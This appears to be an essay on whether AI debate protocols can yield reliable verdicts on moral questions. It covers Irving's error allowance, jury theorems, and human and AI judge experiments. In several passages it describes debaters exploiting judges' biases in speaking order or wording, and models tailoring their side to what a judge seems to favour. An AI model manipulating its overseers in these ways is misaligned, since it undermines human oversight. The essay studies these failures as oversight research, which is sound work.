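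Suppose the true side has the good argument, the false side has a persuasive bad one, and the judge prefers the good one 70% of the time. A "yes" verdict on a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If bad arguments persuade equally well, the ratio is 1. If they persuade better, it falls below 1 and a "yes" counts against the claim. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to which case holds. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong.

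### Starting points

Good argument can lead a judge away from the truth even if the judge's leaf judgements are better than chance. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* (Hayward 2017) explains how this could happen.

Street compares moral reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools, on the assumption that most of our value judgements are false. Hayward thinks evolution supports only a more modest claim, that our starting points are a mixture of true and false beliefs. Selection would have favoured nepotism and discouraged any concern for global justice, and our ancestors do seem to have had those attitudes. We now think they were wrong, so by induction we have probably inherited other errors that we haven't noticed.

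Reflective equilibrium is the usual way to improve such a mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of argument. Debaters push a judge toward it when they expose conflicts between the judge's views. Hayward objects that this method selects views that are coherent and free of conflict, and that non-natural moral truth might be neither. When moral principles conflict, they usually make incompatible demands on us without logically contradicting each other, and perhaps the moral truth makes such demands too.

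In a simple model, a judge considers nine pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differ only in distance, and the judge says whether that difference matters. Each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Alice then persuades the judge to be consistent and apply the most common answer to all nine pairs.

- If distance matters in all nine pairs or in none, consistency raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 73%.
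- If distance matters in some pairs and not in others, with no pattern, consistency lowers it to 53%.

So arguing a judge into consistency helps if moral truth has the pattern that the judge imposes on it. Supervenience doesn't guarantee this, since it allows distance to matter morally when a child is drowning but not when a child is starving. It would be surprising if morality were that patchy, but our surprise rests on another intuition, which might also be unreliable.

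Hayward goes further and suggests that, because people seek coherent moral views, they may not be aiming at non-natural truth. That doesn't quite follow. People might seek coherence because they take it, rightly or wrongly, to be a sign of truth.

### Irving's allowance for systematic error

No human judge will meet these conditions perfectly. Random errors tend to average out over many judgements, but systematic errors don't, because they recur in one direction. Irving points out that systematic human bias could spoil the result even if we explored every branch of a debate, so it is a problem whether or not training works.

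In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from May 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to allow for errors when nobody knows where they are. The post treats the human judge as an oracle H, which takes a question x and returns an answer, possibly a different one each time. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. The assumption is that

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

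Irving then changes the rules. Alice tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it isn't. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks certain questions by giving them the value 1:

- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
- Bob can mark at most a fraction ε of the questions, so that Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x comes from μ.

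The judge's actual errors are one of the sets Bob could mark, so if Alice can win no matter which set he marks, her case doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions. Irving states that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

A complete list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every answer keeps him consistent, and sampling questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

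*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example of an argument that tolerates errors. Alice supports a claim by saying that most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and agree with it. If she counts only 50 such papers, a single mistake overturns her conclusion. If she counts 66, it takes at least 17 mistakes. In the paper's protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, similarly call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

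Alice can argue in this way that the gift would reach the stranger, since she can cite many separate deliveries. She could also put 99 versions of the pond and the button to the judge. But a judge who is wrong about whether distance matters morally will probably be wrong about most of the 99, because the same intuition produces all the answers. Asking many versions protects against a badly worded question or a careless judge, but much less against a mistake that every version brings out.

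### Natural questions and the questions debate produces

Irving's assumption means little until we specify the distribution μ. It could be the natural distribution, which consists of the questions people ordinarily receive, or the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge at the end of their arguments. Irving stresses that these may be extremely different.

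Suppose one in every 1,000 natural moral questions is about distance, and set ε at 1%. Bob can then overwrite every answer about distance and still have nine tenths of his allowance left. Alice can't establish that distance is irrelevant, and she couldn't have established that it matters either. The protocol leaves the question open, which is a reasonable response to doubt about the judge but gives us no verdict to learn from. Setting ε below 0.1% would stop Bob from overwriting all of these answers, but it would assume that judges get at least some questions about distance right.

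Now suppose we measure ε against the induced distribution, and half of the leaf questions in these debates are about distance. If ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite only 2% of the answers about distance, and Alice has a good chance. But this assumes that judges are right about distance at least 98% of the time, which is what we wanted to find out.

Without Bob's rule, the gap between the distributions is more dangerous. If training makes some questions up to k times as common as in ordinary life, the judge's error rate can rise from ε to as much as kε. If k is 100, a judge who is wrong on 1% of natural questions could be wrong on every question in a debate. Irving notes that researchers can always find the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but that the limit on errors is still an assumption under either distribution.

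### How could anyone measure ε?

A judge can meet all these conditions without anyone having a reason to think so. In that case, a person reading the verdict can't learn much from it, just as someone who finds an old thermometer can't learn much from it without some reason to think it's accurate, even if it is.

In a comment on Irving's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about humans that experiments could verify, but many questions have no source of correct answers to compare the judge's answers with. In an analogy Dai added, the judge is replaced by an oracle that determines whether any given computer program eventually stops, and Alice argues about one program. The programs relevant to hers are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would have helped her. Questions about distance are likewise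 a tiny fraction of all moral questions, so Bob could overwrite those answers too.

Irving answered that in some cases we can get more accurate answers by using teams of people with more expertise and more time. If we also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard, we can learn something about ε by comparing these answers with the ordinary judge's. Suppose judges change 5% of their moral answers after a month of careful discussion. If careful discussion always ends in the truth, that suggests ε is about 5%. But if the judges and the experts share a mistaken starting point, both will give the same wrong answer, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

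The other option is to set ε by what is useful. For a task such as AI safety research, one would raise ε until the debates stop making progress and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It seems worse for ethics, where it is hard to say what progress would be apart from reaching more verdicts. Tuning ε this way would show how large an allowance for error the debates can make and still progress, but not how often the judges are wrong.

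### Is ethics a separate problem?

Dai also raised a broader worry in discussions of related work by Irving's team. People sometimes accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, so where a discussion ends may depend on the path it took. Dai thinks people can probably still make philosophical progress, but by a fragile process that may not withstand much outside pressure. Two AI systems trained to win arguments would put a lot of pressure on it.

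Another participant replied that we should separate questions with a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only deliberate about what they want. This participant put ethics in the second group. Choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but on this view that problem is separate from getting debate to work.

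This division of labour is sensible if there are no mind-independent moral facts. A realist can't accept the classification, because on their view ethics has true answers that no amount of computing is guaranteed to reach, so it belongs in neither group.

But the realist can accept part of the point. Debate protocols take human judgement as given, so no improvement to the protocol will explain why human moral judgements should match moral facts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a related limit: for the problems it covers, no protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box can find a flawed step with substantially fewer queries than the paper's own protocol. Further progress therefore requires knowing more about how that judgement works, which in ethics would include knowing why judges have the intuitions they have. Engineers could make debate work in their sense without solving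 the realist's problem. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, apply their argument to AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Someone who wants to learn about ethics from a debate verdict has to address both problems.

Irving was more hopeful than Dai and compared the situation to Newtonian physics. The theory is wrong, but people could tell over what range of sizes and energies they had tested it, and they saw signs of its limits long before anyone had a replacement. Debaters might likewise show that a question lies outside the range where our current theories are reliable, without knowing the better theory. This would suit a protocol that is allowed to leave questions open. But physicists found the limits of Newton's theory through measurements that conflicted with it. The closest equivalent in ethics is a conflict between our intuitions, and if Hayward is right, such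 a conflict need not mean that any of them is mistaken.

### A panel of 101 judges

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that adding judges can compensate for their individual unreliability under two assumptions: each judge is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent. The accuracy of the majority then rises with the number of judges and approaches 100%. For 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 46, compared with 1.5 for a single judge.

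The independence assumption is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even when judges vote in secret and never meet, their votes can be correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence, language or concepts. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Moral judges also share an evolutionary history and, often, a culture.

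Suppose there is a 50% chance that the starting points the judges share are unrelated to moral truth. In that case, they still incline each judge towards one answer with probability 0.6, but this is as likely to be the wrong answer as the right one, so the majority is right half the time. Overall, the probability that the majority is right is

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74,

and the likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. More judges barely help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the accuracy of an ever larger panel approaches the probability that the shared facts favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In this example the limit is 75%, which gives a ratio of 3.

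| Chance that the shared starting points are unrelated to the truth | Majority of 101 is right | Likelihood ratio, 101 judges | Likelihood ratio, unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 46 | no limit |
| 10% | 93% | 13 | 19 |
| 50% | 74% | 2.8 | 3 |
| 90% | 55% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The size of the majority doesn't help either. A split of 61 to 40 is about what we would expect whether the judges' starting points lead them towards the truth or away from it. Further panels don't help if they have the same starting points. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, treating them as independent makes people far too confident.

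It matters which way the unrelated starting points would push. Suppose evolution inclined us to think that distance matters, so that a panel with unrelated starting points would call distance irrelevant only 10% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that the panel has such starting points, a verdict of "irrelevant" has a likelihood ratio of about 9, and a verdict of "matters" has a ratio of about 2. The verdict that goes against the suspected bias is better evidence, which helps Alice. But if we hadn't allowed a 50% chance that the starting points are related to the truth, both ratios would be 1 and neither verdict would be evidence.

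That 50% should reflect how likely we think it is that some answer to the reliability challenge succeeds for judgements like this one. The panel's verdict can't raise it in the original example, because a "yes" is equally probable whether or not the starting points are related to the truth (assuming the claim itself starts at 50%). We would need some other way of testing the judges.

### Basic principles and their applications

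So far the question has been about a basic principle, whether distance matters in itself. Most people who consult a debate will want to know something more practical, such as whether they ought to send £10 to a particular relief agency. If they already accept Singer's principle, and with it the irrelevance of distance, they mostly need to settle the three factual claims about timing, need and cost.

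Suppose again that debate lets the judge get each of these claims right with probability 0.98, and that the rules require the judge to assume the principle. If all three claims are true, the judge says that you ought to give with probability 0.94. If exactly one is false, the judge says so only by getting that claim wrong and the other two right, which has probability 0.02 × 0.98², or about 0.019, so the likelihood ratio is 49. Errors about deliveries also have many different sources, and people can later find out whether the food arrived.

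A verdict of this kind is strong evidence for the conditional claim that if distance is irrelevant and the rest of Singer's principle is true, you ought to send the money. It is not evidence that distance is irrelevant, because the judge was told to assume that. Suppose someone is 60% confident of the principle, and the debate makes them 97% confident of the facts. They should then be about 58% confident that the principle is true and applies to this gift. Better debates about the facts could raise this to at most 60%.

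Applying a principle can also require moral judgement. Singer's principle exempts us from sacrificing anything morally significant, so a judge may have to decide whether a cancelled family holiday counts. The judge's intuition has to track the truth here, just as it did on the question about distance. Debaters could at least list the moral premises their arguments use, so that readers can see what they would have to accept before relying on the verdict.

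We might instead try to support the principle with verdicts about particular cases. If a judge thinks that ignoring the button is as bad as ignoring the pond, that seems to be some evidence that distance is irrelevant, but only if the judge's reactions to such cases depend on what really matters morally.

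## Testing a moral judge without an answer key

A sensible person would test a judge before relying on its moral verdicts. The usual test compares the judge's verdicts with an answer key, a set of answers known to be correct. Ethics has no answer key that both Alice and Bob would accept. Testers can still try the judge on another subject that has a key, or look for signs of unreliability that they can detect without one.

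### Debates with an answer key

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate with human judges. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they were not shown. Two debaters who had read the story argued for the two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. This arrangement, called consultancy, imitates ordinary human feedback at its worst.

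Judges did better after debates than after consultancy, and their mistakes suggest that this advantage would grow with more skilled arguers. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which more skilled debaters would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skilled advisers would do more often. However, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing.

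Judges have no prior opinion about a story they haven't read, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the mainstream science and half of whom were sceptical of it. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

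| Questions | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge couldn't read (2023) | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 41% | 58% | 49% |

Very short debates seem to help less. In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, a chatbot alone got 75% of difficult questions right. People who could talk to it got 69% right, and people who also read one argument for each answer got 73%, so both groups would have done at least as well by copying the chatbot.

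Debate has helped AI judges less consistently. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model answered programming and logic problems, a second criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged them. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticisms. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat the criticisms as testimony instead of checking them.

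All this is fairly good evidence that, on factual questions, good arguments can sway human judges more than persuasive bad ones. It is less informative about errors that debaters can steer judges towards, because these debaters hadn't trained against the judges and so couldn't learn their weak points.

### Does factual accuracy carry over to ethics?

In each successful experiment, the judge had something to check. Michael and colleagues' judges could rely on the quotations, Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited published sources, and an AI judge can work through a piece of code. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to subjects where no program can verify the answer.

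No quotation or source settles whether distance matters in itself. A judge's score on factual debates is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will handle that moral claim, though it is a good guide to how the judge will handle the claims about timing, need and cost. Two judges could give identical answers to every question about stories, viruses and code but disagree about whether distance matters. They would get the same mark on any factual answer key, although one of them would be wrong about ethics.

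Many of the COVID-19 sceptics started from mistaken beliefs, which may make them seem a better model for ethics. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 69%, about as much as the mainstream group's. But sceptics and mainstream judges presumably agreed on much of what would count as evidence, such as laboratory tests of whether masks stop particles. It is much less clear what Alice could show Bob's supporters that they would accept as evidence about distance.

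Debate mostly failed to correct AI judges that started from a false view. The 2026 experimenters instructed some judges to hold a true general view of a topic and others to hold a false one. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the true view went from 91% right before the debates to 93% after them, while those with the false view went from 13% to 8%. Both groups read the same debates, and each moved slightly further toward its starting view. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false view improved, but only from 4% to 20%. Part of this may be obedience, because the judges had instructions to answer from their assigned point of view.

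These AI judges are the closest thing we have to an experiment on moral judges with bad starting points. We know which group started out wrong only because the questions had an answer key. Without one, we would just see two groups, each slightly more confident in its own view after hearing both sides.

In the 2026 experiments, people were right 61% of the time after debates, but 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The experimenters needed an answer key to discover this, so a tester without one who kept only the confident moral verdicts could only hope for a similar improvement. Confidence doesn't always go with accuracy, either. Rahman and colleagues found judges overconfident after both debate and consultancy, most of all when they were very sure, as people on both sides of moral disputes often are.

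### Changes that should make no difference

A tester can also change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the judge's answer changes. If it does, the tester knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even without knowing which.

Professional philosophers do surprisingly badly on such tests. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people related moral cases in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also presented a choice between disease-control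 programmes, describing the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were again no more stable than other academics, even when they reported expertise on the issues in question.

Instability limits a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge decides a set of yes-or-no questions twice, once with Alice speaking first and once with Bob, and the two verdicts differ on 30% of the questions. One verdict in each differing pair is wrong, so at least 15% of all verdicts are wrong and the judge's accuracy is at most 85%. If the verdicts differed on every question, accuracy would be exactly 50%.

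Speaking order seems to matter in AI debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They judged correctly 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. So they sided with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong. A verdict for the first speaker therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which would raise a 50% probability that the first speaker is right to less than 52%.

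This probably overstates the problem. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of the gap may come from differences between the stories. Most of the debates also gave one side rhetorical tricks, which shifted verdicts towards whichever side used them.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between language models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with a weaker model as judge. They first asked four models each of 300 questions several times, then again in different words. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. If the four models changed their answers equally often and independently of one another, each was inconsistent on about 17% of the questions.

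Speaking order mattered again in the debates that followed, but here the second speaker had the advantage and could reply to the first. One remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time and to show the judge their arguments in both orders. We could then accept only the verdicts that are the same both times.

This kind of test works only if everyone agrees that the change is irrelevant. Alice could move the drowning child ten thousand miles away and complain that the judge's answer changed, but she and Bob disagree about whether distance matters morally. Speaking order and equivalent wordings are safer to vary, since hardly anyone thinks that a moral truth depends on them.

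A verdict that depends on speaking order is unsafe, because the same procedure could easily have produced the opposite verdict. Stability tests can therefore disqualify a judge, but passing them is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because a stable verdict can still be wrong. A judge who has firmly believed since childhood that we owe nothing to strangers abroad might pass every one of these tests, and so would the computer stuck on "prime".

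They also reveal errors that debaters could exploit. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, imagines an AI system that can tell that a person's answer to a question would depend on how the system put it. A well-trained debater is in roughly this position. Alice might find that judges side with her if they hear about the rope and the button before the pond, and Bob might find an order that suits him. So testers should let debaters search for wordings and orders that change the judge's mind, instead of trying a few variations themselves. If neither debater can find any, the judge at least has no weakness of this kind that is easy to find.

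### Who seems to be speaking

The source of an argument shouldn't affect whether it is a good one. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants said whether they agreed with each justification and guessed its source. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate. They were less likely to agree with judgements they believed an AI had written, regardless of the actual source.

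The study describes this as a bias against AI, but the suspicion may not have caused the disagreement. People might instead suspect that a machine wrote a justification because they dislike it. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by assigning the labels themselves. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment of this kind, with data from 2024, in which the label did not make political messages less persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar in ethics. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much.

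In an AI debate, the judge knows that both sides are machines, so general distrust of AI should hurt Alice and Bob equally, but a more specific distrust might hurt one more than the other. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people expect AI advisers to be utilitarian, favouring whatever does the most good overall, and trust them less for it. Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to disagree with cost-benefit calculations, possibly because they expected AI to favour such reasoning. Alice's argument compares a small gift with a human life, and a judge might discount it for sounding like a machine, whether or not distance matters morally.

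A judge who is easily impressed by sophistication can make the opposite mistake and reward whichever debater shows more of it. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes an earlier study in which people rated a chatbot's moral reasoning as more sophisticated than humans'. Eyal Aharoni, who worked on the study, thought people could recognise the chatbot's answers because they were "too good".

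Some results from the debates on moral dilemmas suggest that the more persuasive side does not always argue better. Carro and colleagues recorded each model's own view beforehand. Models were more persuasive when they defended that view, but in direct comparisons another AI model rated their arguments *against* it as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the judge or the rater was better at identifying the right side. The debaters also had a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own, and they tended to choose the side that the judge seemed likely to favour. They had not been trained to win debates, and such training would presumably strengthen this tendency.

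We could test more directly whether good arguments move a moral judge more than bad ones by planting flaws. We would take a valid argument for Alice's side and write a second version in which the word "ought" changes meaning halfway through, or the relief agency's figures are false. We would do the same for Bob's side and measure how often the judge prefers the flawed versions. Testers can score this test exactly, because they can recognise an ambiguous word or a false figure without knowing whether distance matters morally. A judge who fails shouldn't judge anything, but one who passes may still start from false moral premises.

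### Choosing methods by their record on checkable questions

Carl Shulman has proposed a more ambitious use of answer keys, described by Bentham's Bulldog, that would compare ways of reasoning rather than judges. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or general approach to forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might rely more on broad theoretical principles or give more weight to simplicity. Testers would see which constitutions do best on checkable questions in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would then put ethical questions to the systems with those constitutions and trust the answers.

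This plan is attractive because nobody has to assess the moral answers. It assumes that the methods that work best where we can check answers also work best where we can't.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this might fail if being right about ethics depends on having the right intuitions. Two systems could share the same winning constitution but disagree about whether distance matters morally. That disagreement wouldn't affect their forecasts of next year's wheat harvest, so they would get the same score. Each could then reason flawlessly from its own intuition to a different conclusion about the refugees.

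The reply is that training a system to be superintelligent might also improve its intuitions. Human intuitions often go wrong because of familiar biases, such as neglecting the scale of problems we can't picture, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't have these. This seems right about scale, since Alice and Bob can both recognise that a system is missing something if it doesn't feel the difference between nine thousand refugees and nine million. But they disagree about whether caring more for a nearby child is a bias, and a system's good record in physics doesn't settle that.

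The test might also select for a constitution that suits physics but not ethics. In physics, experiments regularly overrule intuitions, so a constitution that gives intuitions little weight might well win. A system following that constitution would have very little to reason from in ethics. If the winner owed its success to a preference for simple theories, it would probably side with Alice, because "distance never matters" is simpler than any rule about how much it matters. Simpler theories have often held up in physics experiments, but we have no comparable reason to think that the simpler of two moral principles is more likely to be true.

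Existing AI systems give some further reason for doubt. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report growing evidence that more capable models agree more with human moral intuitions. But they attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive training, and say that a highly capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. A model can agree with human intuitions and still be wrong, but if developers can give equally capable systems different moral outlooks, we can't tell from capability alone which outlook to trust.

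Shulman's plan would probably give us judges who handle evidence and inference very well, which is worth having. It would give them better moral starting points only if the intuitions that make a system successful in other domains also happen to be the right ones for ethics.

### When agreement is evidence

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests using several different approaches and trusting them where they converge. As with the panel of 101 judges, the strength of the evidence from their agreement depends on whether they err independently. If one AI system's "yes" about distance has a likelihood ratio of 3, a second, independent "yes" with the same ratio raises the combined ratio to 9, but a system that always repeats the first one's answer adds no evidence.

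Copies of one model are far from independent. In the 2026 experiments, panels of AI judges discussed each debate before giving a final answer. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. Minority judges gave up 26% of their right answers and corrected 18% of their wrong ones. Whether a judge changed its answer seems to have depended more on being outnumbered than on being wrong.

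This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. The members also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Among people, the most accurate method was to combine individual votes weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Discussion after a debate added nothing. It therefore seems best to collect verdicts before the judges talk to each other.

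Mixing models may help less with moral questions. Models from different companies learn from overlapping human writing, and developers train them to give moral answers people find acceptable, so they may share mistakes much as human judges do.

Agreement is more impressive among judges who had reasons to disagree. We could choose people from societies with very different attitudes to distant strangers, or train models on separate bodies of writing, one of which contained no modern moral philosophy. If they all concluded that distance is irrelevant after hearing good arguments on both sides, we could at least rule out that they had all picked up the view from the same books. No choice of human judges would remove the influence of evolution, but a verdict for Alice would go against the bias we suspect.

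The forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* proposes treating convergence as a question for psychology. It asks whether some series of arguments could lead everyone to the same moral view, with each person accepting every premise along the way, and whether other equally acceptable arguments would lead people to a different view. Testers could start by giving similar judges different series of good arguments about the drowning child and the distant stranger. If some series reliably ended in "yes" and others in "no", good arguments would be leading some of these judges to a false answer.

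According to the post, whether the shared view is *really* true makes no practical difference. A realist has to disagree, because if everyone converged on the false view that distance matters, they would keep money they ought to send.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also separates consensus from truth. Forecasters can practise on short-term predictions and learn from the results, but we never get such feedback in ethics. We can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but this doesn't establish whether they are right.

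Carlsmith's aim differs somewhat from the realist's. Carlsmith wants to build AI systems that do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether ethics has an objectively correct method. Very advanced systems will probably be *able* to reason this way, so the harder part is getting them to do it. Carlsmith suggests training them on excellent examples of human philosophy, having the best human judges evaluate their reasoning, and letting them reflect on their ethical views in a contained setting to see what views they reach.

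This aim gives us something to test against. Comparing a judge with people who have more time, as Irving suggests, would measure exactly what Carlsmith wants, although we would have to decide whose reflection counts. One reader of the essay objected that much of human philosophy must be wrong, since people disagree so much. A realist could accept all the results of such a test and still ask why reflection should lead to the truth about distance.
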